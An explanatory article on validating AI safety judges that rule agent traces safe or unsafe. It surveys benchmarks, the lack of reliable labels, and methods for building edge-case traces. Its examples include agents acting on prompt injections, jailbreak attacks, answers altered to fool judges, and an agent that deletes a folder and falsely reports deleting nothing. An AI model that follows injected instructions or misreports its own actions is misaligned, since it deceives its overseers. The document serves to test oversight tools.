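# Testing safety judges with constructed edge-case traces that have no label

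## Safety judges, traces and missing labels

A safety judge is a language model that reads the record of what an AI agent did, together with a written policy, and rules the behaviour safe or unsafe. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, an email account or a file system, to work through a task in several steps for a user. The step-by-step record of one run is called a trace, and it includes the user's request, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, and its final reply. Researchers use safety judges to score agents in benchmarks, and a company can use them to screen completed runs, because agents produce traces much faster than people can read them. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, estimate that a verdict costs between 0.02 and 1.5 cents, depending on the judge.

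Anyone who relies on a safety judge needs to know how often it is wrong. Testers usually check its verdicts against traces that people have already labeled. Those traces mostly show familiar situations, so testers also construct traces to cover rare and borderline ones. For many of the constructed traces, nobody can say with authority what the right verdict is.

### What a judge receives and returns

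Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared drive. The agent lists the folders, moves some duplicates to an archive, and opens a file with an uninformative name to find out where it belongs. The file holds another team's passwords and access keys. The agent leaves the file in place without using them, and its final reply warns the user that everyone with access to the drive can read them. The policy forbids using or sharing other people's credentials, deleting files without confirmation, and sending data outside the company, but it has no rule about opening files.

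The judge takes a policy $\pi$ and a trace $\tau$ and returns a verdict $v$, either SAFE or UNSAFE. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write this as $v = J(\pi, \tau)$. Yuan, He and colleagues (2024), in *R-Judge*, write a trace as a user instruction $u$ followed by units $(t, a, f)$, where $t$ is the agent's thought, $a$ is its action, and $f$ is the feedback from the environment. In the credentials trace, one unit has "open this file" as its action and the passwords as its feedback, and the later units are the evidence that the agent left the passwords alone.

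Judges differ in how they reach a verdict. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) give general-purpose models a short definition of "safe" and "unsafe" and ask for a one-word verdict. Yuan and colleagues ask for a written analysis followed by a one-word verdict. Wang and Gao ask for a risk score from 1 to 5 and count 3 or more as unsafe. Judges sometimes return no usable verdict. In Wang and Gao's comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid judgment on only 58.8% of traces, and its 98.7% accuracy on one collection is based on 151 of 500 records.

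A fixed rule would be cheaper than a language model and easier to inspect, but it can miss important distinctions. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) criticise the rule-based checker of AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, because it can class an agent as unsafe for a risky action it never carried out. Similarly, a rule that flagged every run in which an agent opens a credentials file would not distinguish the agent on the shared drive from one that stole the passwords.

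### How testers validate a judge

Testers normally compare a judge's verdicts with labels that people assigned after reading the same traces. They usually treat "unsafe" as the positive class. Recall is then the share of unsafe traces that the judge flags, specificity is the share of safe traces that it clears, and precision is the share of flagged traces that are unsafe. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

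R-Judge is an early collection made for this purpose. Its makers count 569 records, while Weng and colleagues give 571, and Li and colleagues and Wang and Gao give 564. The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. Six annotators, all co-authors of the paper, labelled the records and cross-checked the labels to reach a consensus. Of the eleven models that Yuan and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 74.45%. Its recall was 85% and its specificity about 52%, so it flagged nearly half of the safe records. F1 penalizes such errors lightly when so many records are unsafe, and a judge that labelled every record unsafe would score 69%. Newer judges do far better, and Wang and Gao report 93.4% for GLM-5.2. This leaves little room for improvement, since Luo and colleagues found that a single human annotator matches the R-Judge labels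 only 95.7% of the time on average.

ASSEBench, built by Luo and colleagues, is larger, with 2,293 records. They ran three models (Gemini-2.0-Flash-thinking, GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet) on four existing agent benchmarks, collected 13,587 records, and reduced these by discarding invalid entries and balancing the rest. Human experts labeled each remaining record safe or unsafe and flagged the borderline ones, which Weng and colleagues put at about 10% of the collection. A security subset of 817 records covers deliberate attacks on the agent and has one label per record. The other 1,476 records cover harm that the agent causes unprompted. They also have a strict and a lenient label, because the annotators returned to the borderline cases and judged them under both standards.

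Those paired labels show how much a judge's score depends on the label standard. Against the strict labels, Claude-3.5-Sonnet was right on 83.5% of records and GPT-4.1 on 78.2%. Against the lenient labels for the same traces, Claude-3.5-Sonnet fell to 74.1% and GPT-4.1 rose to 90.0%. Which judge was more accurate therefore depended on how the annotators had settled the borderline cases.

ATBench is the most recent and most artificial of the three collections. Li and colleagues generated all 1,000 of its traces. For each one, a planning model received a type of risk and a set of tools and wrote a blueprint that specified the user's task, the steps, the point at which the risk appears, and whether the agent would ultimately behave safely. Other model components then wrote the request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies. The traces average about nine turns and 3,950 tokens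 (a token is a word or a fragment of one), several times longer than R-Judge's. After automatic filtering, five reviewers from the author team checked the whole collection, with two reviewing each trace and a third settling disagreements. They corrected five of the safe/unsafe labels, which left 503 safe and 497 unsafe traces. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 on ATBench, at 76.7%.

High agreement with any of these collections is evidence that a judge reproduces people's verdicts on similar traces. It is weaker evidence about anything else, and validated judges do fail on unfamiliar material, as discussed in "Choosing which edge cases to construct".

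### Origin and label are separate questions

Labelled traces can be synthetic. In ATBench, a model wrote every trace and people checked every label. R-Judge is partly synthetic too. Li and colleagues describe it as a collection of real agent records, but Yuan and colleagues, who built it, report a mix of sources. They took 414 records from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Another 81 came from ToolEmu, where GPT-4 simulates the tools and invents their results, and 24 came from AgentMonitor, a study of monitoring agents while they run. The annotators made a further 55 themselves, partly by replacing the risky actions in ToolEmu records with safe ones and partly by inventing cases and polishing them with ChatGPT. (The four figures sum to 574, five more than the stated total of 569.) So at least 136 records, close to a quarter, contain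 tool results that a model made up or behaviour that somebody wrote for the dataset.

ASSEBench comes closest to actual agent behaviour because working models chose the actions, but the tasks came from benchmark designers, and experts repaired some flawed records by hand. Asking where each part of a trace came from (the request, the actions, the tool results) is therefore more useful than calling the whole trace real or synthetic.

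Whether a trace has a label depends on something else entirely, namely whether people have read it and ruled on it. All four combinations occur:

| | People have labelled it | Nobody has labelled it |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent actually ran** | An ASSEBench record in which GPT-4o worked through a task and experts ruled on the result | One of the 13,587 records that Luo and colleagues collected, before any annotator saw it |
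| **Somebody constructed the trace** | An ATBench trace after the reviewers' audit | The credentials-file trace |

Canonical examples are traces from actual runs that people accept as typical cases of a behaviour. They belong in the top row, usually in the left-hand cell. The cell with the credentials file is the hard one for a tester.

### Why a constructed trace may have no label

The simplest reason a trace has no label is that nobody has read it yet. A model can write a thousand traces in the time a person takes to read a few, and the gap is worse for long traces. Reading all of ATBench twice means reading nearly eight million tokens. Labels missing for this reason can be added with enough time and money.

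A second possibility is that the maker declared an intended label and nobody checked it. Most constructed traces begin this way, since the maker usually sets out to write a safe or an unsafe one. The ATBench audit found five wrong verdicts in a thousand, but only after a filter in which a language model compared each label with the agent's behaviour. The reviewers also judged only whether the trace supported the existing label, which is an easier standard to meet than reaching the same label independently. The error rate for unfiltered traces could be much higher.

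An intended label can also record the wrong fact. A maker who inserts a malicious instruction into a tool result knows that the trace contains an attack, but that doesn't establish whether the agent followed the instruction. Wang and Gao revised the labels of two of the four collections they used, TraceSafe and MCPHunt, so that an agent that resisted an attack would not count as unsafe.

Informed people may also read the trace carefully and still disagree, because the policy is vague or has no rule for the case. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that groups users by their browsing behaviour for a marketing team. Whether this is ordinary analytics or a privacy violation depends on whether the users consented, and the trace does not include that information. In the credentials case, the trace includes all the facts, but the policy has no rule for it.

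Applying a labelling rule from another paper does not obviously settle the case. Under R-Judge's curation standard, a record is unsafe if it falls into one of ten types of risk, including privacy leakage, and safe if the agent could have caused harm but did not. The agent on the shared drive probably counts as safe under this standard, because no credentials left the drive. Wang and Gao's standard also covers unauthorised behaviour. Nobody explicitly authorised the agent to open another team's file, but a request to tidy a drive might reasonably include permission to look at what is on it. Li and colleagues' prompt defines a safe agent as one that takes no unsafe actions, but this does not determine whether opening the file was unsafe.

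Only someone with authority over the policy can settle a case like this, by adding a rule on whether agents may open files that belong to other teams. A tester who picks "safe" without such a rule and scores judges against that label measures how often the judges share the tester's opinion. The section "Using disagreement between judges and between people" covers how much people disagree about such cases and what a tester can learn from the disagreement.

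### Why an older judge cannot fill the gap

When human labels are missing, testers sometimes compare a judge's verdicts with baseline labels, which are verdicts from an earlier or trusted judge. For example, a company that replaces its judge will have the old judge's verdicts on past traffic. A newly constructed trace has no baseline label because no judge has evaluated it. The tester could run the old judge on the trace to get one, but a match would show only that the two judges agree.

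Using an existing judge's verdicts as baseline labels can mislead a tester. Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark of 2,000 test cases, uses a small model trained as its evaluator, with a reported accuracy of 91.5% on a random sample. When Luo and colleagues checked the same model by hand across all 2,000 cases, they found somewhat lower accuracy and a tendency to class safe behaviour as unsafe. The model matched the original labels on 85% of ASSEBench's 1,476 safety records. If a tester had used its verdicts on those records as baseline labels, a flawless new judge would have scored 85%, and an exact copy of the old judge would have scored 100%. The problem is likely to be worse for edge cases, because the old judge has been tested least on them.

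### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before language models. They use "oracle" to mean any procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. A program that sorts a list has a trivial oracle, but a program that simulates the weather may have none, or the only one may be to redo the whole calculation by other means. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable", whether they have no oracle at all or have one in principle that takes too much work to use. In 2015 Earl Barr and colleagues surveyed the field's responses to the "test oracle problem", as it is now usually called.

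Both of Weyuker's cases occur in the testing of safety judges. For a trace that nobody has read, or one with an unchecked intended label, an oracle often exists but takes a lot of work to use. Competent people with enough time could read the trace and apply the policy. The credentials trace has no oracle until somebody amends the policy.

The problem can also affect the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which judges had to tell factual answers from false ones written by a language model. A misconfigured length limit cut many of the false Turkish answers down to a few words. One judge scored about 64% in Turkish and 96% in English, and the gap persisted when Ballı enlarged the sample from 50 items to 500. It disappeared once he corrected the limit. His statistical checks all missed the fault, which he found only by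 reading the raw answers. The test used question-and-answer items rather than agent traces, but a trace generator could fail in the same way.

A tester therefore needs to know both whether a constructed trace contains what its maker intended and what verdict the trace deserves. A program can sometimes check the content. If a tester makes the credentials trace by inserting one step into an existing trace, a program can compare the two texts to confirm that the step is present and that nothing else changed. But comparing texts can't establish whether that step makes the trace unsafe.

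When the correct output is unknown, the standard approach in software testing is to check how two outputs compare. A tester may not know whether the agent that opened the credentials file deserves "safe" or "unsafe", but can still be confident that a second version, in which the agent also logs in with the passwords, should not get a more favourable verdict. "Testing a judge with pairs of traces" develops such expected relations between verdicts.

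## Choosing which edge cases to construct

A model can write traces much faster than people can check them, so a tester has to decide which unusual situations are worth constructing. One way is to compare the situations that the canonical examples cover with those that the policy could apply to, and to construct traces for the most serious gaps. The tester also needs some idea of what confuses judges, which they can get from studies of judges on unfamiliar material.

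### Why agreement on familiar examples is not enough

Most of the direct evidence concerns judges that read a harmful request and a chatbot's answer, then decide whether the answer is harmful. Researchers use these judges to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which an attack on a chatbot obtains a harmful answer. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, notes that almost every paper on such attacks takes this rate from an automated judge, and that researchers rarely check the judge.

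*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four openly available judges on 100 answers, 50 of them harmful, from a public dataset that people had already labelled. WildGuard was right on 93% of them, Llama Guard 3 on 92%, the HarmBench classifier on 83% and ShieldGemma on 70%. The researchers then changed the writing style of the answers and asked for new human labels, which matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. In one style, however, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful answers, up from 6. When the researchers instead altered the answers to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers.

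*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger study, in which researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods, ranging from asking directly to automated attacks that reword the request. People scored the answers from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label 4,272 more. They reviewed 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

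They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, mostly on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would score 50%. Overall, AegisGuard was right 51% of the time, Llama Guard 3 54%, JailJudge 56% and the HarmBench classifier 59%. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier scored 92% and 83% on Eiras and colleagues' unaltered sample.

Accuracy also depended on the category of harm and on the combination of attack and victim model. For requests made without an attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. Choosing a different cutoff for "harmful" would not have helped much. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

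These figures probably overstate how badly the judges would do in ordinary use. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, first screened all the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. The researchers did this to save money, since most attacks fail and one method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. But the screening removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and the only harmless answers left were ones StrongREJECT had misjudged. It also removed any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. The labelling rule counted compliance as harmful even if the instructions would not work, so a judge with a narrower definition of harm would be marked wrong for applying it.

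The paper contradicts itself on several numbers, so its results are worth checking against the released data before reuse. Its abstract gives 6,642 labelled answers, which matches the sum of the two batches of labels, but its introduction gives 6,442. It also reports 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which is the wrong way round. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, since the paper also states that higher harm scores were rarer. If so, only about 22% of the labelled answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful.

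Errors of this size can change which attack looks strongest. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, a kind of correction discussed in "Reporting constructed and canonical results together". They plot the corrected rates but don't tabulate them. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N fell from the highest success rate to the lowest because its many attempts had triggered a large number of false alarms from the judge.

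There is less evidence on agent traces, but it supports the same conclusion. Wang and Gao compared four generative judges with JEV, a model that answers fixed questions with probabilities and writes no explanation. On 5,219 traces from four collections, JEV had an average F1 of 77.8%, compared with 74.1% for GLM-5.2, the best generative judge. JEV caught more of the unsafe traces than GLM-5.2 but raised more false alarms.

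These averages hide large differences between collections. GLM-5.2 caught 88% of the unsafe traces in R-Judge, 60% in TraceSafe (altered tool-use traces), and 31% in MCPHunt, which tracks credentials and other data as agents move them between connected services. Someone who validated GLM-5.2 only on R-Judge would expect it to miss about one unsafe trace in eight, but it missed more than two in three on MCPHunt. Some of this gap may come from the labels, because Wang and Gao revised the TraceSafe and MCPHunt labels themselves. They recommend independent review in future work.

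Missing verdicts can also be concentrated in one kind of trace. On Wang and Gao's 500 ATBench traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid verdict for 54% of the safe traces but only 6% of the unsafe ones. A tester should therefore count missing verdicts separately for each kind of trace.

### Finding the gaps

The first step is to list the canonical examples and record which clause of the policy each one concerns and what the agent did. Suppose the company with the shared drive has 40 of them. Crossing the three clauses of its policy with what the agent did might give the following counts:

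| | Had the chance and held back | Tried and failed | Did it without permission | Did it with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Using or sharing credentials** | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| **Deleting files** | 0 | 1 | 14 | 6 |
| **Sending data outside** | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Thirty of the 40 examples show an agent doing something forbidden without permission, and five cells are empty. Cells with one or two examples are not much better, because a judge that is wrong on half of such cases would still get two out of two right a quarter of the time.

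The empty cells on the right also expose problems with the policy. The deletion rule has an exception for confirmed deletions, but the rule on sending data has no exceptions. Read literally, it forbids an agent from emailing a customer an invoice even when the user asks it to. The company probably didn't intend this, and it should amend the rule before anyone uses it to test a judge.

The table has only one feature besides the clause, and a real test would include more. Some features, such as who gave permission, can change the right verdict, while others should not affect it but might still mislead a judge. The studies above suggest including writing style and the model that produced the trace, and trace length is another candidate.

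The number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. Adding three possible origins for the risky idea (the user, a tool result or the agent itself), two positions in the trace and three kinds of final reply would turn the 12 cells into 216. To keep the number of tests manageable, software testers often require only that every pair of feature values occur together in at least one test. Fewer than 20 traces would meet that requirement here, although they could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values combine. The tester can also drop any combinations that are impossible.

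A grid built from a policy's clauses misses situations that no clause mentions. For example, the table has no row for opening files, so it would not have led the tester to the credentials trace. The tester can find cases like this by listing everything the agent can do with its tools and looking for actions the policy does not cover.

The last step is to rank the gaps by how much harm wrong verdicts would cause. The expected harm from a gap is $n \times e \times c$, where $n$ is how often the situation arises, $e$ is the judge's error rate on it, and $c$ is the harm from one error. The tester doesn't yet know $e$, which the test is meant to measure, but can rank the gaps by $n \times c$, the harm if the judge got every such case wrong.

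This calculation should include both false alarms and missed cases. If the company's agents send 200 invoices a day, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each false alarm, a judge that flagged every invoice would waste about 33 hours of work a day. An agent that tries to log in with someone else's password may be very rare, but one missed case could give an intruder access to the company's systems. Both situations deserve constructed traces, but a rare situation in which an error would waste only a few minutes probably doesn't.

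### Kinds of edge case

Some kinds of edge case are likely to come up under almost any policy. The table gives an example of each from the shared drive.

| Kind of edge case | Example | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction that the agent resisted | A file contains an instruction to email the passwords to a stranger, and the agent ignores it | Did the agent act on the attack or only read it? |
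| Attempted harm that failed | The agent tries to log in with the passwords, and the server rejects them | Does an attempt count if nothing came of it? |
| A broken rule with a good outcome | The agent deletes a file without confirmation, and the file turns out to be malware | Does a good result excuse the breach? |
| An alarming but authorised action | The drive's administrator confirms that the agent should delete 4,000 files | Did someone entitled to give permission give it? |
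| A violation early in a long trace | The agent sends a file outside the company at step 3, then sorts folders for 60 steps | Is the early step enough to make the whole trace unsafe? |
| An account that contradicts the actions | The agent deletes a folder and reports that it deleted nothing | Which is the better evidence, the actions or the report? |
| A situation the policy omits | The agent opens the credentials file and leaves the passwords alone | Does any rule apply? |

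Resisted injections show why it matters to define the kinds of edge case before assigning labels. If a collection labels every trace that contains an attack as unsafe, a judge can score well just by detecting attacks. Wang and Gao's revised labels for TraceSafe and MCPHunt separate unsafe behaviour from resisted injections and from "signal-only" cases, which appear to be traces with a warning sign but no unsafe act. Their prompt for the generative judges also distinguishes an agent that was exposed to a risk from one that adopted it, attempted the harmful act or completed it.

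After the revision, the judges flagged safe traces at very different rates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 124 of the 270 safe traces in TraceSafe, while GLM-5.2 flagged 11 of the 261 on which it gave a valid verdict. Wang and Gao don't report results for resisted injections alone, so it is unclear how many of the false alarms were on those traces. A tester can find this out by recording the kind of each constructed trace and counting the errors for each kind.

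The right verdict on attempted harm depends on the standard. Wang and Gao instruct the judge to count a failed action as an attempt only if the action was unauthorised or unsafe in itself, so the failed login would count and an ordinary permitted request that returned an error would not. Under R-Judge's standard, the failed login might be safe because it caused no harm. The tester has to decide whether the policy counts attempts before giving such a trace an intended label.

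Under Wang and Gao's prompt, an unsafe act also still counts as unsafe if the agent later defends against it, even though the defence may reduce the consequences. An agent that deleted a folder without confirmation and then restored it from a backup would therefore still be unsafe. The malware example is harder because the good outcome came from the breach itself, and a company might reasonably want an exception for it.

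Alarming but authorised actions test whether a judge considers context. *CASE-Bench*, a benchmark by Guangzhi Sun and colleagues, tests this with chatbot requests. It places each of 450 harmful-looking requests in one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people label each of the 900 resulting items. A judge that reacted only to the request would give the same verdict in both contexts, so it would be wrong about one of them whenever the human majority differed. However, Wang and Gao instruct judges that a harmful act can be unsafe even if the user asked for it. A good set of traces would therefore include actions that the right person approved, actions that the wrong person approved, and actions that nobody could properly approve.

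Existing results on long traces are hard to interpret. On the traces that both JEV and GLM-5.2 judged, GLM-5.2's F1 fell from 78.5% at 5 to 8 steps to 50.6% above 16 steps. But 1,195 of the 1,252 longest traces came from one collection, MCPHunt, where GLM-5.2 did badly overall. Without MCPHunt, F1 fell from 90.0% to 73.1%, but only 57 traces had more than 16 steps. Constructed traces could separate the effect of length from that of the collection. The tester would take a short trace with a violation near the start and add harmless steps after it, changing only the trace's length and the violation's relative position.

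When an agent's account contradicts its actions, the trace must contain enough evidence to show the account is false. Wang and Gao warn judges that a request to a tool does not prove that the tool carried it out. If a constructed trace includes a request to delete a folder but no result, the agent's claim that it deleted nothing might be true. The trace must therefore also include the tool's confirmation that the folder was deleted.

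A scoring scale can, without anyone noticing, determine the verdict in situations the policy omits. On Wang and Gao's five-point scale, a score of 3, which counts as unsafe, covers both limited but concrete risks and cases where the evidence is "genuinely conflicted". A judge that followed the scale could therefore return "unsafe" because it could not resolve the case. Their judges can also report that the evidence is insufficient or the authorisation unknown, but the final verdict uses only the score. When a trace shows a situation the policy omits, a tester should keep those extra answers, because they may help distinguish a judge that detected the gap from one that applied its own rule.

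### Systematic coverage and searching for failures

A tester can cover edge cases systematically by filling in a grid, deciding in advance which situations to include and keeping every valid trace regardless of how the judge rates it. *C SafeQA*, a dataset of harmful requests to chatbots, starts with 269 risks, each written as a direct request and as a statement meant to draw out harmful content. It then applies 21 kinds of change, 9 of which suit only one of the two forms, to produce 8,877 altered prompts for each model under test. Because the plan is explicit, readers can work out which combinations the dataset contains and lacks.

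A tester can instead search for failures by writing or altering many traces, running the judge on them, and keeping those it gets wrong. A search can find problems that nobody thought to put in a grid, and one confirmed failure proves that the judge can fail in that way. But the share of failures in the resulting collection doesn't measure how often the judge fails in ordinary use. If a judge is wrong on 1% of 100,000 traces, a thorough search would collect 1,000 errors, and the judge would score 0% on that collection despite being right on 99% of the traces.

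JudgeStressTest, which accompanies *A Coin Flip for Safety*, is a collection of this type. It contains 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label, so their average accuracy on it cannot exceed 25%. To test whether such answers are also hard for a judge not used to select them, the researchers left out each judge in turn and selected answers that the other three all got wrong. The remaining judge was right on only 17% to 30% of these, well below its overall accuracy. The judges therefore seem to share weaknesses, so failures found with one judge are worth trying on another.

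Some of the 971 answers in JudgeStressTest may have the wrong human label, because selecting cases where judges disagree with people also selects people's mistakes. The researchers' review of 90 assignments suggests an error rate of about 5%. At that rate, about 137 of the 2,746 answers in the balanced set would have wrong labels, and JudgeStressTest could contain a disproportionate share of them.

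The researchers also made ReliableBench by ranking the 100 requests by judge accuracy and keeping the top 41. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline reported as 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Some of this gain is probably luck, since the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. ReliableBench may still be useful for comparing attacks, where judge errors are a nuisance, but it would be a poor test of a judge because it leaves out the cases most likely to cause errors.

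Searching is harder when the traces have no labels, because the tester needs another way to decide which verdicts are failures. If the tester uses a second judge for this, the search will also collect cases where the second judge is wrong, just as Best-of-N collected false alarms. The more traces the search tries, the more of these cases it will find. A person should therefore check each apparent failure against the policy before the tester counts it. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the judge is sound, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many traces the tester tried and how varied they were.

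The two methods work well together if the tester keeps their results separate. The grid gives an error rate for each kind of situation, and the tester can then focus the search on the situations where errors would do the most harm. If the search finds a failure that fits no cell, the tester can add the missing feature to the grid and construct more traces that have it, keeping each trace whether or not the judge gets it right.

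## Constructing the traces

A tester can get a trace of a chosen situation in three main ways. A program can make a small, fixed change to an existing trace, a language model can rewrite parts of an existing trace, or several models can write a new trace from a plan. The unedited original of an edited trace is called its clean parent. The methods differ in how much of the parent they keep, how much work they take, and how far the tester can trust the intended label.

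A single edge case helps compare them. A shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and its policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying. In the clean parent trace, a customer asks for an $80 refund on a damaged kettle. The agent looks up the order, runs an identity check that the customer passes, issues the refund, and thanks the customer for confirming who they are. The tester wants a trace in which the agent skips the check but still pays the right person.

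### Mechanical edits to a good trace

A program can take a trace that is known to be good and damage it in a known way. When a judge is asked which of the two versions is better, the correct answer is the original. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) calls this "gold-labelling by degradation". Nobody has to read the traces to label them, provided that the edit always makes the trace worse. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which exposes any preference for the trace shown first.

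KC applies this to text answers, for example by dropping sentences or altering numbers, and defines nine edits for agent traces. The table's right-hand column gives a possible effect of each edit on the refund trace.

| Edit | What the program does | Possible effect on the refund trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupt an argument** | Reverses a text value or shifts a number in a tool call | The agent refunds the wrong amount |
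| **Swap a tool** | Replaces a tool's name with another from the same trace | The agent calls the refund tool when it should look up the order |
| **Invent a tool call** | Inserts a made-up call between real steps | The agent calls a tool that does not exist |
| **Remove a required argument** | Deletes a value that the tool needs | The refund request has no amount |
| **Add a spurious argument** | Adds a nonsense value to a tool call | The order lookup includes a meaningless extra field |
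| **Drop a step** | Removes one step other than the last | The agent skips the identity check, or skips the order lookup |
| **Corrupt a tool result** | Changes the text that a tool returned | The identity check returns a garbled answer, and the agent pays anyway |
| **Stop early** | Cuts the trace off at the midpoint | The agent never issues the refund |
| **Pad with repeats** | Appends redundant copies of earlier steps | The agent looks up the order twice, or pays twice |

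All nine edits make the agent's work worse, but not all of them make it less safe. An agent that stops before issuing a refund has let the customer down without breaking the identity rule. A nonsense field in an order lookup probably harms nobody. Padding the trace with a repeated lookup is harmless, but a repeated payment costs the shop $80. If a tester labelled all nine damaged traces unsafe, a judge that correctly cleared the harmless ones would be marked wrong.

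KC's label compares two traces, which suits a judge that picks the better one. A safety judge usually reads one trace and returns one verdict, so the tester needs an edit that breaks a particular rule. In the refund case, the tester would delete the identity check rather than a random step. "Testing a judge with pairs of traces" describes a program that injects faults into support-desk traces.

Mechanical edits take very little compute because the program needs no model to make them. Everything outside the edit is identical character for character. Most of the work is finding parents that really are good. KC's agent tasks are hand-made demonstrations, and the paper gives no results for judges on them. In its test of the text version, one small model preferred the original answer 66% of the time in Swahili and 83.5% in Hindi. KC warns that using traces from existing tool benchmarks would require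 more careful checks that the references are correct.

When a program deletes a step from a trace, other steps may still refer to it. If the program deletes the identity check, the refund agent's final reply still thanks the customer for confirming their identity. The new trace contains both a skipped check and a false statement, and a judge might flag it for either one.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by checking whether each edit makes sense and cutting off the rest of the trace after it. They ran five models on tasks from a tool-use benchmark and kept only the perfect runs. For each step, they checked which of 12 kinds of fault could plausibly occur there, ruling out, for instance, database commands in a field that accepts only numbers. Code then made the edit, sometimes using details from a language model, such as a believable name for a nonexistent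 tool. The final collection has about 90 traces for each kind of fault.

Each trace ends at the edit, so no later step can contradict the edit. This format suits a judge that screens an agent's actions before they take effect, but it works less well for a judge of completed runs, which normally end with a reply to the user.

Some of the 12 kinds of fault are clearly safety failures, such as sending a password-like key to a weather tool. Others are ordinary defects that damage a trace without necessarily making it dangerous, such as a tool description that no longer states whether a field takes a number or text. Chen and colleagues count all of them as unsafe. They found that judges' accuracy correlated strongly with their skill at handling structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. This may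 be because many of the edits change structured data. A tester who relies on such edits could therefore be measuring how well a judge reads tool calls.

Their results also show why the test should include the clean parents. In one setting, GPT-5 mini flagged 92% of the edited traces, averaged over the 12 kinds of fault, but it also flagged 83% of the unedited ones. (The paper's own "unsafe" average for this model is 86%, apparently because it includes the unedited traces.) A tester who ran only the edited traces could have mistaken the 92% for excellent detection, when the model was flagging nearly everything.

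### Model-written edits to an existing trace

Some faults affect several parts of a trace. If the refund agent skips the identity check, its reasoning before the refund and its final reply should change too. A language model can make these changes together, though it may also change parts the tester wanted to keep.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, present an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that includes this method. It takes a recorded agent run and the rubric that the judge will apply, and can edit the run in either direction, so that it breaks the rubric or so that it satisfies it. The process has four parts:

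1. A planner model reads the trace and lists the edits needed, each aimed at a particular message.
2. An editor model works through the list and rewrites the agent's messages, taking the earlier edits into account.
3. A summariser model keeps a running account of the conversation as it changes, so that the editor has the right context.
4. An optional verifier model reads the result and decides whether it now breaks or satisfies the rubric as intended.

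A person can then accept, edit or reject the trace. The user's request and the messages that the planner left alone stay fixed, but anything within a rewritten message can change. The editor might change what the agent asked a tool to do but leave the tool's old answer in place, which would make the trace inconsistent.

Dev and colleagues tried the tool on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents. They edited traces to produce 16 that were meant to violate the rubric and 16 that were meant to satisfy it, with two of each kind for each of eight categories of harm. Human reviewers had to change 14 of the intended violations but only 2 of the other traces. Dev and colleagues say this was mainly because safety training limited the ability of GPT-4o, the editing model, to write violations.

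Four judges then read the finished traces. The table shows how many intended labels each matched, with exact binomial 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Violations flagged, of 16 | 95% interval | Compliant traces cleared, of 16 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 14 (87.5%) | 62–98% | 15 (93.75%) | 70–100% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 14 (87.5%) | 62–98% | 15 (93.75%) | 70–100% |
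| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 14 (87.5%) | 62–98% | 12 (75%) | 48–93% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 11 (68.75%) | 41–89% | 15 (93.75%) | 70–100% |

Dev and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 tends to miss subtle violations and that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to flag corrected traces. These are reasonable guesses, but the best and worst judges differ by only three traces on each type of error. Even the lowest and highest scores in the table, 68.75% and 93.75%, differ by only four traces.

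All the judges read the same traces, so a paired comparison is fairer than comparing the intervals. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if Claude Opus 4.5 missed both of the violations that GPT-4o missed, plus three more. Even then, if the two judges were equally good, each of the three disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all three favouring the same judge would be $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 25\%$. Six disagreements in the same direction would be needed to bring this below 5%. At a rate of three per 16 traces, that means about 32 traces, or more if any disagreements went the other way.

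GPT-4o may also have had an advantage as a judge, because it wrote the edits and might detect them more easily. However, reviewers had rewritten parts of most of the violations, and Llama 4 Maverick scored just as well. A tester can rule out this advantage by using an editor that is not one of the judges.

Based on the reported figures, judging all 32 traces cost about 40 cents with the most expensive judge. Making each trace takes one planning call, several editing and summarising calls, and sometimes a verification call. The largest expense is probably the time people spend reading and repairing the traces.

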